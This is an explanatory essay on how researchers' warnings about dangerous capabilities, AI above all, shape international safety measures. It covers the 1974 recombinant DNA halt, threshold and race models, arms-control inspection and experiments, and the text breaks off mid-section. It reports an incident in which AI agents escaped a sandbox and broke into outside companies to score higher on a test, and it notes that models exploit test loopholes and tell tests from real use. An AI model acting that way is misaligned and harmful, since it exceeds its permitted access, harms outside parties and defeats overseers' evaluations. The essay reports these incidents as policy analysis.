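# Research Alerts and International Cooperation on Early AI Safety Measures: The Evidence and the Nuclear and Biological Precedents

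## What research alerts and early safety measures are

Scientists sometimes warn that a new capability is dangerous before governments have rules for it, and ask for precautions in the meantime. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), for example, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked biologists throughout the world to put off two types of gene-splicing experiment until the hazards had been assessed. They feared that altered bacteria might carry drug resistance or cancer-causing genes out of the laboratory.

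Their letter was a research alert, a public or confidential warning by researchers, based on findings or analysis, that a capability is dangerous or soon will be. The halt they wanted was an early safety measure, a precaution people agree on before serious harm has occurred or full regulation exists. Researchers have issued alerts about nuclear physics, biology and, in growing numbers since 2023, artificial intelligence. In each field the dangerous capability could spread across borders, so a precaution in one country was much less useful if others carried on.

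In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which experts from more than 30 countries and international bodies advised on, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too soon may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Those who support an early safety measure judge that acting too soon would probably do less harm than waiting too long. That judgment is easier to defend when the measure is easy to undo, which is one reason researchers often ask for temporary measures.

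### Dual-use technology and frontier models

Most alerts concern dual-use technology, meaning knowledge or equipment that serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Taken literally, this covers nearly all of biology and most of computing, so officials have looked for narrower definitions. The *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* from ASPR, the US health department's emergency preparedness office, summarises the US government's 2012 policy, which singles out life-sciences research whose results somebody could foreseeably and directly misapply to pose a significant threat. The British research funder UKRI uses a broader definition. Its *Statement on research with potential misuse risk* also includes research that could cause harm through the accidental release of an organism, even if the work would be of no interest to a weapon-maker.

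American terms are also changing. A 2025 executive order required agencies to revise or replace the policy then in force, and the White House science office issued a new one on 20 July 2026. According to *Life Sciences Research*, a University of Notre Dame guide for its scientists, the new policy defines "dangerous gain-of-function" research as work that enhances a biological agent in ways that make it more dangerous. Because definitions differ, two governments may interpret the same alert about "dual-use research" differently.

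The AI counterpart is the frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes that there is no single agreed definition. The companies that signed safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit used the term for general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) applies it to systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report for China's World Internet Conference, also define frontier models by capability and deliberately set no threshold for computing power.

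Lawmakers tend to use a numerical threshold to decide which AI models to regulate. *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer can calculate that figure before training starts, but nobody can determine a model's capabilities that early. The threshold has quickly become dated. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had used less computation than this, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that McCandlish wants the threshold cut to 10^25 and wants regulators to consider capabilities too. By January 2027, and every year after that, California's technology department must recommend whether to update the definition.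 Until the state changes it, the law could miss the models that concerned the researchers whose warnings helped to inspire it.

### What an alert rests on

Some alerts rest on a demonstration that something dangerous already works in a laboratory or a test. Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta, pointed to such results in a personal comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies. Two sets of tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, show that AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) can now find and exploit vulnerabilities in real software. A sceptical government can ask to see the result again, but that doesn't settle how closely the test resembles real use. For AI, this has become harder to judge, and reassuring results are weaker evidence than they used to be, because models now more often distinguish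 tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, as Bengio and colleagues report.

A forecast alert is based on analysis of something that has not happened yet. The biologists of 1974 acknowledged that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The main text of *Pacing the Frontier* is also a forecast. Its signatories believe that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and see a real risk that capabilities will then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Forecasts can come early enough for precautions to be easy. They are also the easiest alerts to dismiss, because a critic can reject an assumption without finding fault with any data.

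The line between demonstrating a danger and forecasting one is not always sharp. In 2025, several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, although the companies had not demonstrated this danger.

An incident alert reports something that has already gone wrong. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the episode forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An incident like this shows that such a failure is possible, but people can still disagree about whether it was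 due to one company's poor security or was an early case of a more general problem. Outsiders may also depend heavily on the company involved for information about the incident.

### The main early measures

Withholding publication requires the least from a state. A laboratory withholds a method or result, or shares it only with people who need it, and journals screen submissions. Publishers and editors who met at the World Health Organization in September 2025 compared their screening tools, which were author declarations, expert review and procedures for escalating doubtful papers. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* also records their complaint that definitions of dual-use research differ. Withholding fails as soon as one journal, preprint server or rival laboratory publishes the work anyway.

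A moratorium is an agreed temporary halt to a defined kind of work. Each laboratory gives up experiments it considers worthwhile, trusting that the others will do the same. The work has to be defined precisely enough for everyone to know what is off limits, and the moratorium needs some condition for ending. OpenAI's pause in July 2026 was hardly a moratorium, since it bound only OpenAI.

Under a containment standard, work continues behind physical or digital barriers that keep a dangerous organism or AI system from reaching the outside world. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* sets out two principles that biologists adopted in 1975, that researchers should plan containment as part of the experiment and that they should match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible. Laboratories must then grade their experiments and pay for the barriers, and a state can write the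 grades into its funding rules. The usual barrier in AI is a sandbox, which restricts what a system can reach, for instance by cutting off the internet, but OpenAI's agents got out of one.

Joint testing means that companies or governments examine a model together, or examine each other's models. The developer has to open its system to outsiders who may be competitors, which companies find hard even when they favour joint testing in principle. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models earlier in 2026. Joint testing is also awkward between states, because testing whether a model can break into computer networks also reveals something about a state's own offensive abilities to the other side.

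An incident channel is an agreed line that one government uses to tell another about a serious accident or event. It works only if the first government knows about the accident, which depends on domestic reporting. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such requirements are still unusual. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries as of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, so many governments with a channel to Washington or Beijing would have little to report through it.

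Limits on development are the most demanding measure, because they govern what a laboratory may build. In AI, this is now called "pacing", which *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. Unlike a moratorium, which stops a type of work at once, a limit on development allows the work to continue up to a specified point and sets a condition for going further. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed "common limits" of this sort, which each company would promise not to cross until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

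Pachocki would base the limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in using loss as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Even if companies agreed on a perfect measure, they would still face threshold uncertainty, the problem of not knowing at what point a danger becomes catastrophic.

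Measures also differ in how easy they are to verify, meaning how easily someone can check whether a party is keeping an agreement. A government can test an incident line by calling it, but an unpublished result or a training run in another country's data centre is harder to detect.

### Five levels of effect

People who ask whether an alert "worked" often mean different things. An alert can make the front pages and change nothing else, so it helps to separate five levels of effect and look for a specific sign of each.

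| Level | What has happened | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Press, public or officials take notice | Coverage in major outlets; public replies |
| Official agenda | Officials treat the issue as one that needs a decision | A place on the agenda of a summit, ministry or legislature |
| Commitment | A government or laboratory promises a specific measure | A text or announcement that names who will do what |
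| Implementation | People carry the measure out | Staff, money, filed reports, experiments left undone |
| Lower risk | Harm is less likely or less severe than it would have been | Only indirect signs, such as barriers that hold under test |

*Pacing the Frontier* quickly reached the level of attention. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) covered it in the business magazine *Fortune* the day after the statement was published. Getting an issue onto the official agenda, which political scientists call agenda-setting, takes more than attention. This issue was on the agenda by mid-September 2026, though not necessarily because of that statement. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Presidents Trump and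 Xi.

The same meeting shows that it can be hard to tell how far states have committed to a measure. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that US officials announced plans for an incident line on AI risk before the two presidents met, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. One side's announcement of a plan is more than an agenda item but less than a promise between two states, and the plan is not implemented until the line exists.

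An alert does not have to go through the levels in order. Laboratories can adopt a measure before governments have discussed it. The 1974 halt went from request to practice without legislation, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as voluntary and "universally observed". Governments also build institutions that lack the means to act. Most of the 24 countries in the assessment by Qiao and colleagues scored relatively well on institutions and organisation, but worse on technical evaluation and verification.

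Lower risk is the level that matters most, but almost nobody can observe it, because a catastrophe that a precaution prevented looks the same as one that was never going to happen. The best evidence available is usually that people implemented a measure, together with some reason to think it works.

### Why sequence does not prove cause

If a government acts in September after an alert in July, the timing is weak evidence that the alert caused the action. The same technical advance may have alarmed researchers and officials separately, in which case the government would have acted anyway. People also retell the warnings that came before a treaty and forget those that led to no action, so the remembered cases overstate how often alerts work.

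On 4 August 2026, US congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter by name in *STATEMENT* (Gottheimer, 2026). Such a citation proves that a research alert reached somebody, but not that it changed anyone's mind, because politicians like to quote experts in support of what they already wanted. The lack of a citation proves even less if the warning was confidential. California, for example, exempts incident reports to its emergency office from the state's public records law.

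The more specifically a measure matches an earlier request, the stronger the evidence that the request influenced it. In September 2026, legislators in the New York State Assembly (2026) called for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. Their vocabulary is close to that of the July statement, but their request is different. The employees had asked the US government to support an international effort, whereas the legislators called on the laboratories to negotiate among themselves. The resemblance suggests that the statement influenced how the legislators described the problem, but it does not establish whether the statement influenced the policy they proposed.

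A measure that follows an alert may already have been under way. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that they were building on existing work to monitor model releases, so they cannot claim sole credit for later progress on monitoring. Historians also tend to find that events began earlier than first thought. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* traces discussion of the hazards of gene splicing to a 1971 summer school in Sicily, where about eighty people argued over them until midnight. Accounts of the debate often begin two years later, with a conference in June 1973.

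Events other than the alert, such as an accident, an election or a rival's breakthrough, can prompt a government to act, even if they came shortly before the alert. OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape one week before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared. Gottheimer mentioned both, but he drew the need for mandatory rules from the break-ins and only then endorsed the letter. This suggests that the letter gained an ally in Congress, but that much of his sense of urgency came from the incidents.

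## Theory: how a warning can change what governments do

Timing alone is weak evidence that an alert led to a policy, so anyone making that claim must also explain how the alert could have had that effect. Political scientists and economists offer several explanations. A warning might change what officials believe, identify a danger point that all countries have reason to avoid, or change how much risk rivals take in racing each other. On some of these accounts, a true and well-meant warning can make matters worse.

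### Expert influence

Governments do not always know what their interests are. A minister who does not know what destroys the ozone layer cannot tell whether banning certain chemicals would help or hurt the country. The political scientist Peter Haas argued in *Introduction* (1992), the opening essay of a journal issue on epistemic communities, that such uncertainty gives experts their influence. Epistemic communities are networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a practical aim.

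The influence of an expert network grows in steps. Officials realise that they do not understand a problem and turn to the experts, who explain how it works and so shape what the officials come to want. If members of the network establish themselves in ministries and international secretariats, their view can outlast the original alarm. A government they have persuaded may then persuade others.

Officials often need a shock before they ask for help, because they do not always notice how little they understand. The shock may be a crisis, but Haas adds that experts can also cause a shock when a scientific finding reaches the news and alarms the public and policymakers together. This is the part of the theory closest to a research alert. A shock also weakens the usual obstacles to a new idea, since leaders are less sure who their allies are and established procedures may stop working.

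Haas made cautious claims. Earlier studies of American science policy had found that scientists had little influence and soon lost it. When the evidence is ambiguous and experts are divided, officials tend to decide on political grounds. Some scholars think leaders defer only to advice that serves aims they already have. An alert can therefore backfire if it turns a quiet consensus into a public dispute, because ministers can then pick the expert who agrees with them.

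Nuclear arms control shows how such ideas can spread between countries. Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traced the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences back to a network of American experts. There had never been a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed powers, so leaders relied on the experts' theories of how one might start. The US government based its negotiations on these ideas, and they spread to the Soviet Union. The experts belonged to several factions that disagreed on some points but had some common ground against shared rivals, and most military leaders found their theories odd.

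If Adler is right, researchers do not have to persuade two governments at once, because the first can pass the idea on to the second. But this can take a long time. The economist Thomas Schelling published what Adler considers the best short statement of the theory in 1961, eleven years before the treaty.

The effect of a warning also depends on its timing. The political scientist John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), explained agenda-setting in terms of three elements that develop largely independently: problems that officials notice, solutions that specialists have worked out, and the political situation. An issue moves up the agenda when someone joins them during a brief opening, for instance after an accident or an election. OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had escaped gave officials a vivid problem in July 2026, and *Pacing the Frontier* offered them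 a proposal a week later.

Kingdon studied the US federal government, but a measure between states needs openings in at least two capitals at about the same time, which must be rarer. Creating an opening before anyone has a good measure ready is also risky, because officials may adopt whatever proposal is already available. In AI, one such proposal is a crash programme. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that in 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. An official who has just learned how powerful AI may become could draw that conclusion as easily as the one intended by the researchers who gave the warning.

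### Coordination around a danger point

Experts might convince every government that a danger is real and still not persuade any of them to hold back, because each would rather leave that to the others. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. All the countries would be better off if they all held back, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do.

The economist Scott Barrett (2012), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, showed that a sharp danger point can deter countries from cheating on an agreement. Suppose countries know exactly how much restraint they need to avoid a catastrophe, and avoiding it is worth far more than it costs. A country that cheats would bring the catastrophe on itself as well as everyone else, so "nature herself enforces" the agreement, in Barrett's phrase. The countries still need a treaty, but only so that each can count on the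 others to show restraint.

It is rare to know a threshold exactly. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out how much uncertainty an agreement can survive. In a simplified version of their model, a catastrophe occurs unless the countries' total restraint reaches some threshold. Nobody knows where the threshold is, but everyone knows that it is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width *w*. Within that range, one more unit of restraint raises the chance of safety by 1/*w*. To a country that would lose *L* in a catastrophe, that unit is worth *L*/*w*. If a unit costs *c*, the country has a reason to keep its promise only if

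*L*/*w* > *c*.

Suppose each of ten countries would lose 20 in a catastrophe and 1 for each unit of restraint it provides. If they know that 100 units in total would prevent the catastrophe, they can agree to provide 10 each. A country that broke the agreement would save at most 10 and lose 20, so each has reason to keep it. The outcome in which no country acts is worse but just as stable, because a country acting alone would have to give up 100 to avoid losing 20.

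Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 50 to 150, a width of 100. One more unit of restraint is worth only 20/100 = 0.2 to the country that provides it, and it costs 1. Every country therefore cuts its restraint to zero. Each loses 20, although they could have guaranteed their safety for 15 each.

If researchers narrow the range to between 95 and 105, a width of 10, each unit is worth 20/10 = 2. Restraint holds again, and it is in the countries' interest to go to the top of the range, at 10.5 units each.

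In this example, whether countries show restraint depends on whether the range is wider or narrower than 20. Narrowing it from 100 to 25 would teach researchers a great deal but leave countries' behavior unchanged, while narrowing it further to 15 would lead countries to show restraint. Groups of students in a laboratory changed their behavior almost as abruptly. An alert can also work by raising the loss that countries expect. With a width of 100, restraint would hold if each country expected to lose more than 100. Countries do not need to know the exact loss, since an even chance of losing 10 or 30 counts the same in this model as a certain loss of 20.

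By the same arithmetic, an accurate alert could backfire. If governments trusted the range of 95 to 105 and new research showed that the threshold could be anywhere from 80 to 120, a unit would be worth only 0.5 and the agreement would collapse. Researchers might also find that the danger is much closer than anyone thought, so that safety requires 250 units. Each country would then have to give up 25 to avoid losing 20, and would rather accept the risk.

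This model favours cooperation in some ways. It assumes identical countries that choose once, suffer the same loss and agree about the odds. The range of possible thresholds also has a sharp upper limit at which everyone can stop. Barrett found that without such a limit, uncertainty about the threshold normally makes coordination collapse, whether or not extreme values are likely.

There isn't even an agreed unit for setting limits on frontier AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Researchers therefore probably have a better chance of convincing governments that the loss would be enormous than of telling them where the danger begins.

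Countries on the wrong side of the dividing line need another reason to keep their promises. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest penalties, like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. In the example with a width of 100, a penalty of just over 0.8 for each unit a country falls short would be enough. They warn that waiting for better science is risky because signs of an approaching threshold tend to arrive late, when little can be done except adapt.

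### Races and what rivals know

Countries in the threshold model gain nothing by being first. The AI company employees who signed the July 2026 statement were worried about competitive pressure, so a different kind of model is more useful for understanding their concern.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

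A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 minus *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

How much safety the teams choose depends on what they know. With *n* teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, each chooses µ/(*en*). A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weak teams take the most risk. If all the capabilities are public, the leader chooses its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*. In each case the maximum is 1. For two teams, these formulas give the following chances of disaster:

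| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (µ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own. If teams do know their own, it is less clear whether hiding their rivals' capabilities also reduces the risk. When each team knows only its own capabilities, the main danger is that every team is weak, because only then does a reckless team win. When capabilities are public, a strong leader also cuts corners if it sees a rival close behind. Making capabilities public reduces the risk only in the third row, where enmity is moderate and cutting corners makes a large difference.

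Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect the outcome. Their races between two states vary in decisiveness, meaning how reliably a small lead turns into victory. A state whose score is 0.1 ahead wins 62% of the time at a decisiveness of 5 and 99% of the time at a decisiveness of 50. They found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. For one set of values, with enmity at 0.9, the two were equally risky at a decisiveness of about 6. Public information makes less decisive races safer because a state that is far behind can see that it would gain little by taking risks.

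Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Soviet rockets. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the US government that a close rival was ahead in space, so President Eisenhower gave new urgency to a delayed American satellite project. The Soviet Union also boasted about its long-range missiles but kept the real number secret. The US Air Force believed that it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. When the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

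The missile case only partly fits the theory. The United States had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning the truth. False beliefs may have started the build-up, but it continued for other reasons.

Both models leave out an alert's main function, which is to inform governments of a danger, because the competitors in them already know that cutting corners can cause a disaster. A government that saw no danger would have no reason to take precautions, since their only other effect in these models is to slow it down. Telling that government about the risk is very likely to help.

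An alert that demonstrates a dangerous capability can backfire because it also shows rivals that someone can build it, and perhaps how far along that developer is. In these models, it is most likely to backfire when the rivals are hostile and closely matched, and a small lead would decide the race.

A forecast can do harm without revealing any secrets. If researchers say that a breakthrough is close and the path to it is clear, governments may conclude that moving slightly faster will win the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that something similar happened with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published openly. Once the uncertainty shrank, funding surged and caution declined. In theory, then, reducing uncertainty about where a danger begins helps countries coordinate, but reducing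 uncertainty about how to win makes them more reckless.

A warning's effect also depends on which governments it persuades. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a state that takes disaster seriously will still lower its own standards if its rival cuts corners on safety. An alert that persuades only Washington or only Beijing would therefore lose some of its effect even in the country it persuades.

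But a race is not inevitable. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model, if rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable, that state will not use a risky technology until it catches up. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. An alert could help start such a bargain by identifying the technology to give up.

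### Inspections that reveal too much

If two governments agree to hold back, each will want to check that the other is complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that most arms control fails at inspection, because inspectors who see enough to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

In their model, one state can secretly arm and the other tries to detect it. A simple example, which ignores the difference between present and future gains, shows how much the second state has to detect. Suppose a secret effort costs 1 and has a one-in-ten chance of producing weapons worth 30. Cheating then gains the first state 0.1 × 30 − 1 = 2 on average. If keeping the agreement is worth 5 to that state, cheating is unattractive only if the state would lose that reward at least 40% of the time. Successful efforts always come to light, which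 accounts for 10%, so the second state has to detect at least a third of the failed efforts to make up the rest.

If one state can check another's compliance with satellites and spies, an agreement can work without inspectors. If it needs inspectors, the inspected state has to weigh what else they will see. When the least intrusive inspection that would catch cheating still exposes too much, no agreement is possible, even if both states would prefer one and neither plans to cheat.

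Coe and Vaynman found this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and throughout the Cold War. Iraq had nothing to hide, by their account, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Britain resisted inspections in the interwar years for fear of exposing its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which governments could count through espionage. These three arms competitions account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

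An analysis in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, looked beyond the US-Russian relationship and concluded that arms control is possible even when relations are tense, though it also stressed the balance between transparency and secrecy. The lesson for researchers is to ask for measures that a suspicious rival can check from outside. Such checks are difficult in AI, because an outsider can photograph a data centre but cannot see what the computers inside are doing. An alert may backfire if it persuades governments that only very intrusive inspection would be enough, because they may then decide that no agreement is worth pursuing.

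### How an agreement ends

Researchers often ask for temporary measures, which raises the question of when to lift them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a workshop paper from July, reviewed treaties on weapons, climate and the ozone layer. None of them specified a goal that would end the treaty once met. Their exit terms mostly covered states that wanted to leave early. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, allows a member to withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea used this clause, and many other members still do not accept that it has left.

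Finke imagines an agreement between the NATO countries and China to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. Some countries stay outside it, and no member can switch off another's computers. Members comply mainly to protect their reputations. They would need conditions for raising the cap, and Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, in order of importance: how accurately they track the risk, how much sovereignty they leave to states, how easily others can verify them, and whether earlier treaties have used them.

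No option does well on everything. A fixed time limit is easy to verify, but it doesn't show whether AI has become safer, and companies could spend the waiting period preparing to restart. A run of years without serious AI incidents would be reassuring only about the weaker systems that the agreement still allowed, and somebody who wanted to keep the cap could stage an incident. Finke rates only progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope as highly accurate, but nobody has yet worked out how to measure that progress.

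Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement and a new organisation that would spend that time writing the conditions. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the members could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier, with four months' notice, because of extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long, and members would need time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

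The cap is weakest at the end of its fifth year, because extending it requires agreement and a government that wants it to end can refuse to accept any conditions. That government's rivals would know the date in advance and could prepare for it. If the countries were closely matched by then, the cap would expire just when race models predict the most corner-cutting. Researchers who call for a pause could make this less likely by stating from the start which findings would persuade them that it was safe to continue.

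## Experiments and surveys: how people and officials respond to warnings

Researchers can test how people respond to warnings by giving information to some students, mayors or members of the public and not to others, a comparison that is impossible for the Cold War. If they choose the recipients at random, a later difference between the groups is good evidence of the information's effect. But none of these participants governs a state with a rival, so it is less clear how far the results apply to leaders who do.

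### Games with a hidden danger point

Barrett and Dannenberg tested their threshold model on 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, who played for real money in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on chips and a separate €20 to cover losses. A student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

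Ten groups knew they needed exactly 150 chips. The other forty knew only a range centred on 150, in which every number was equally likely. With these stakes, the model predicts that cooperation will fail once the width of the range exceeds about 16 chips.

| Chips needed | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
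| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that did not make certain of avoiding the loss still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it, but with a range of 140 to 160, every group suffered the loss. Cooperation therefore broke down about where the model predicted.

The model predicts that students facing the wider ranges will buy nothing, but many bought their ten cheap chips and no others. Governments might respond to a vague warning in much the same way, taking a cheap step such as setting up a telephone line and leaving the expensive precautions to others.

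An earlier experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), found that players cooperated just as well when they did not know how large the loss would be, but that cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the threshold for that loss was. The objection that nobody knows exactly how bad an AI catastrophe would be therefore concerns the less damaging kind of uncertainty. Cooperation suffers most when players don't know the odds, which is closer to the situation in AI.

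The students in Magdeburg knew the range from the start, whereas a research alert reaches governments that are already following a course of action. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested a situation closer to this one in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. They put 240 people from an Australian university into groups of six and gave each person $40. In each of ten rounds, players could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a common fund. If the fund ended below the threshold, they lost 90% of their remaining money.

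Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range to $84–$156 or $108–$132.

To compare the groups fairly, Hurlstone and colleagues counted how many had paid in at least $120. Nine of the ten groups that knew the threshold reached that amount, but only three of the ten that received no warning did. The wide warning made little difference, as four of ten groups reached $120. Seven of ten did after the narrow warning. With so few groups, the difference between three and seven could be due to chance. The evidence that the narrow warning made people pay more is firmer, since contributions in the second half of the game were clearly higher than in groups without a warning.

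Contributions jumped in the round after the narrow warning and then declined. Only two of these ten groups reached $132, or $22 a person, which would have made them completely safe. These results suggest that researchers should plan for the months after an alert as well as for its release. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier game in which a halfway target modestly improved groups' chances of reaching the final one. They also note that people contribute more when they face an uncertain threshold than none at all, so even an imprecise warning of a danger point may do some good.

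Real states would probably find cooperation harder than these players did. The games make the same simplifications as the model, and the experimenter who announced the range had no reason to deceive the players, whereas a government may suspect that a foreign laboratory's warning is meant to slow it down. But states can also threaten penalties and spend years building trust, which the players could not. The direction of the result is therefore more useful than the numbers, and there is no reason to expect the dividing line for AI to be at 10% or any other figure from an experiment.

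### What mayors did with research findings

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with Brazilian mayors and other municipal officials. Voters elect the mayors directly, and the mayors have considerable power over local policy, so they have more in common with heads of government than students do.

In the first experiment, 764 officials guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality, then could bid for the results of a real study using tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they offered the equivalent of about $36. Officials who saw the results moved their estimates towards them, and moved further if the study was large. Whether the study came from the United States or a developing country made no difference.

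About a quarter of the officials did not change their estimates. But on average, they were as receptive to findings that contradicted their views as to findings that confirmed them. This is some evidence that leaders don't listen only to advice that suits them, although most mayors probably had little at stake in a question about test scores.

The second experiment measured what mayors did. It began at a convention in 2016 with the mayors of 1,818 municipalities. Hjort and colleagues invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes. Of those invited, 37.9% came. Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later.

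In the group without invitations, 31.7% of municipalities were using reminder letters. Attending the session raised the likelihood of using them by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from zero to about 20 points. Tax officials whose mayors had attended also had more accurate beliefs about the letters, which suggests that the information had spread within the town hall.

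A short, well-presented warning of lost revenue probably changed policy in some places. But the conditions were very favourable, because reminder letters are cheap, bring in money and offend few people, and the mayors heard about them from an organisation they trusted. Hjort and colleagues also could not rule out that a recommendation without any evidence would have worked as well.

The Brazilian result is more relevant to measures that a state can take alone and with little sacrifice, such as a standard form for reporting AI incidents, than to a limit on AI development. A limit would require a government to give up a great deal, and its value would depend on what a rival did. Even for the easier measures, researchers cannot assume that officials have heard an alert just because it was sent to them, since most of the invited mayors never came to the session.

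There is less evidence of this kind about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that researchers have surveyed political elites less often than the public or AI experts. Most experiments on AI warnings have used members of the public, who can influence a government but do not negotiate on its behalf.

### How the public responds to warnings about AI

Some critics think warnings about human extinction distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. If so, an alert about extinction could strengthen support for regulating that risk but weaken support for regulating current harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

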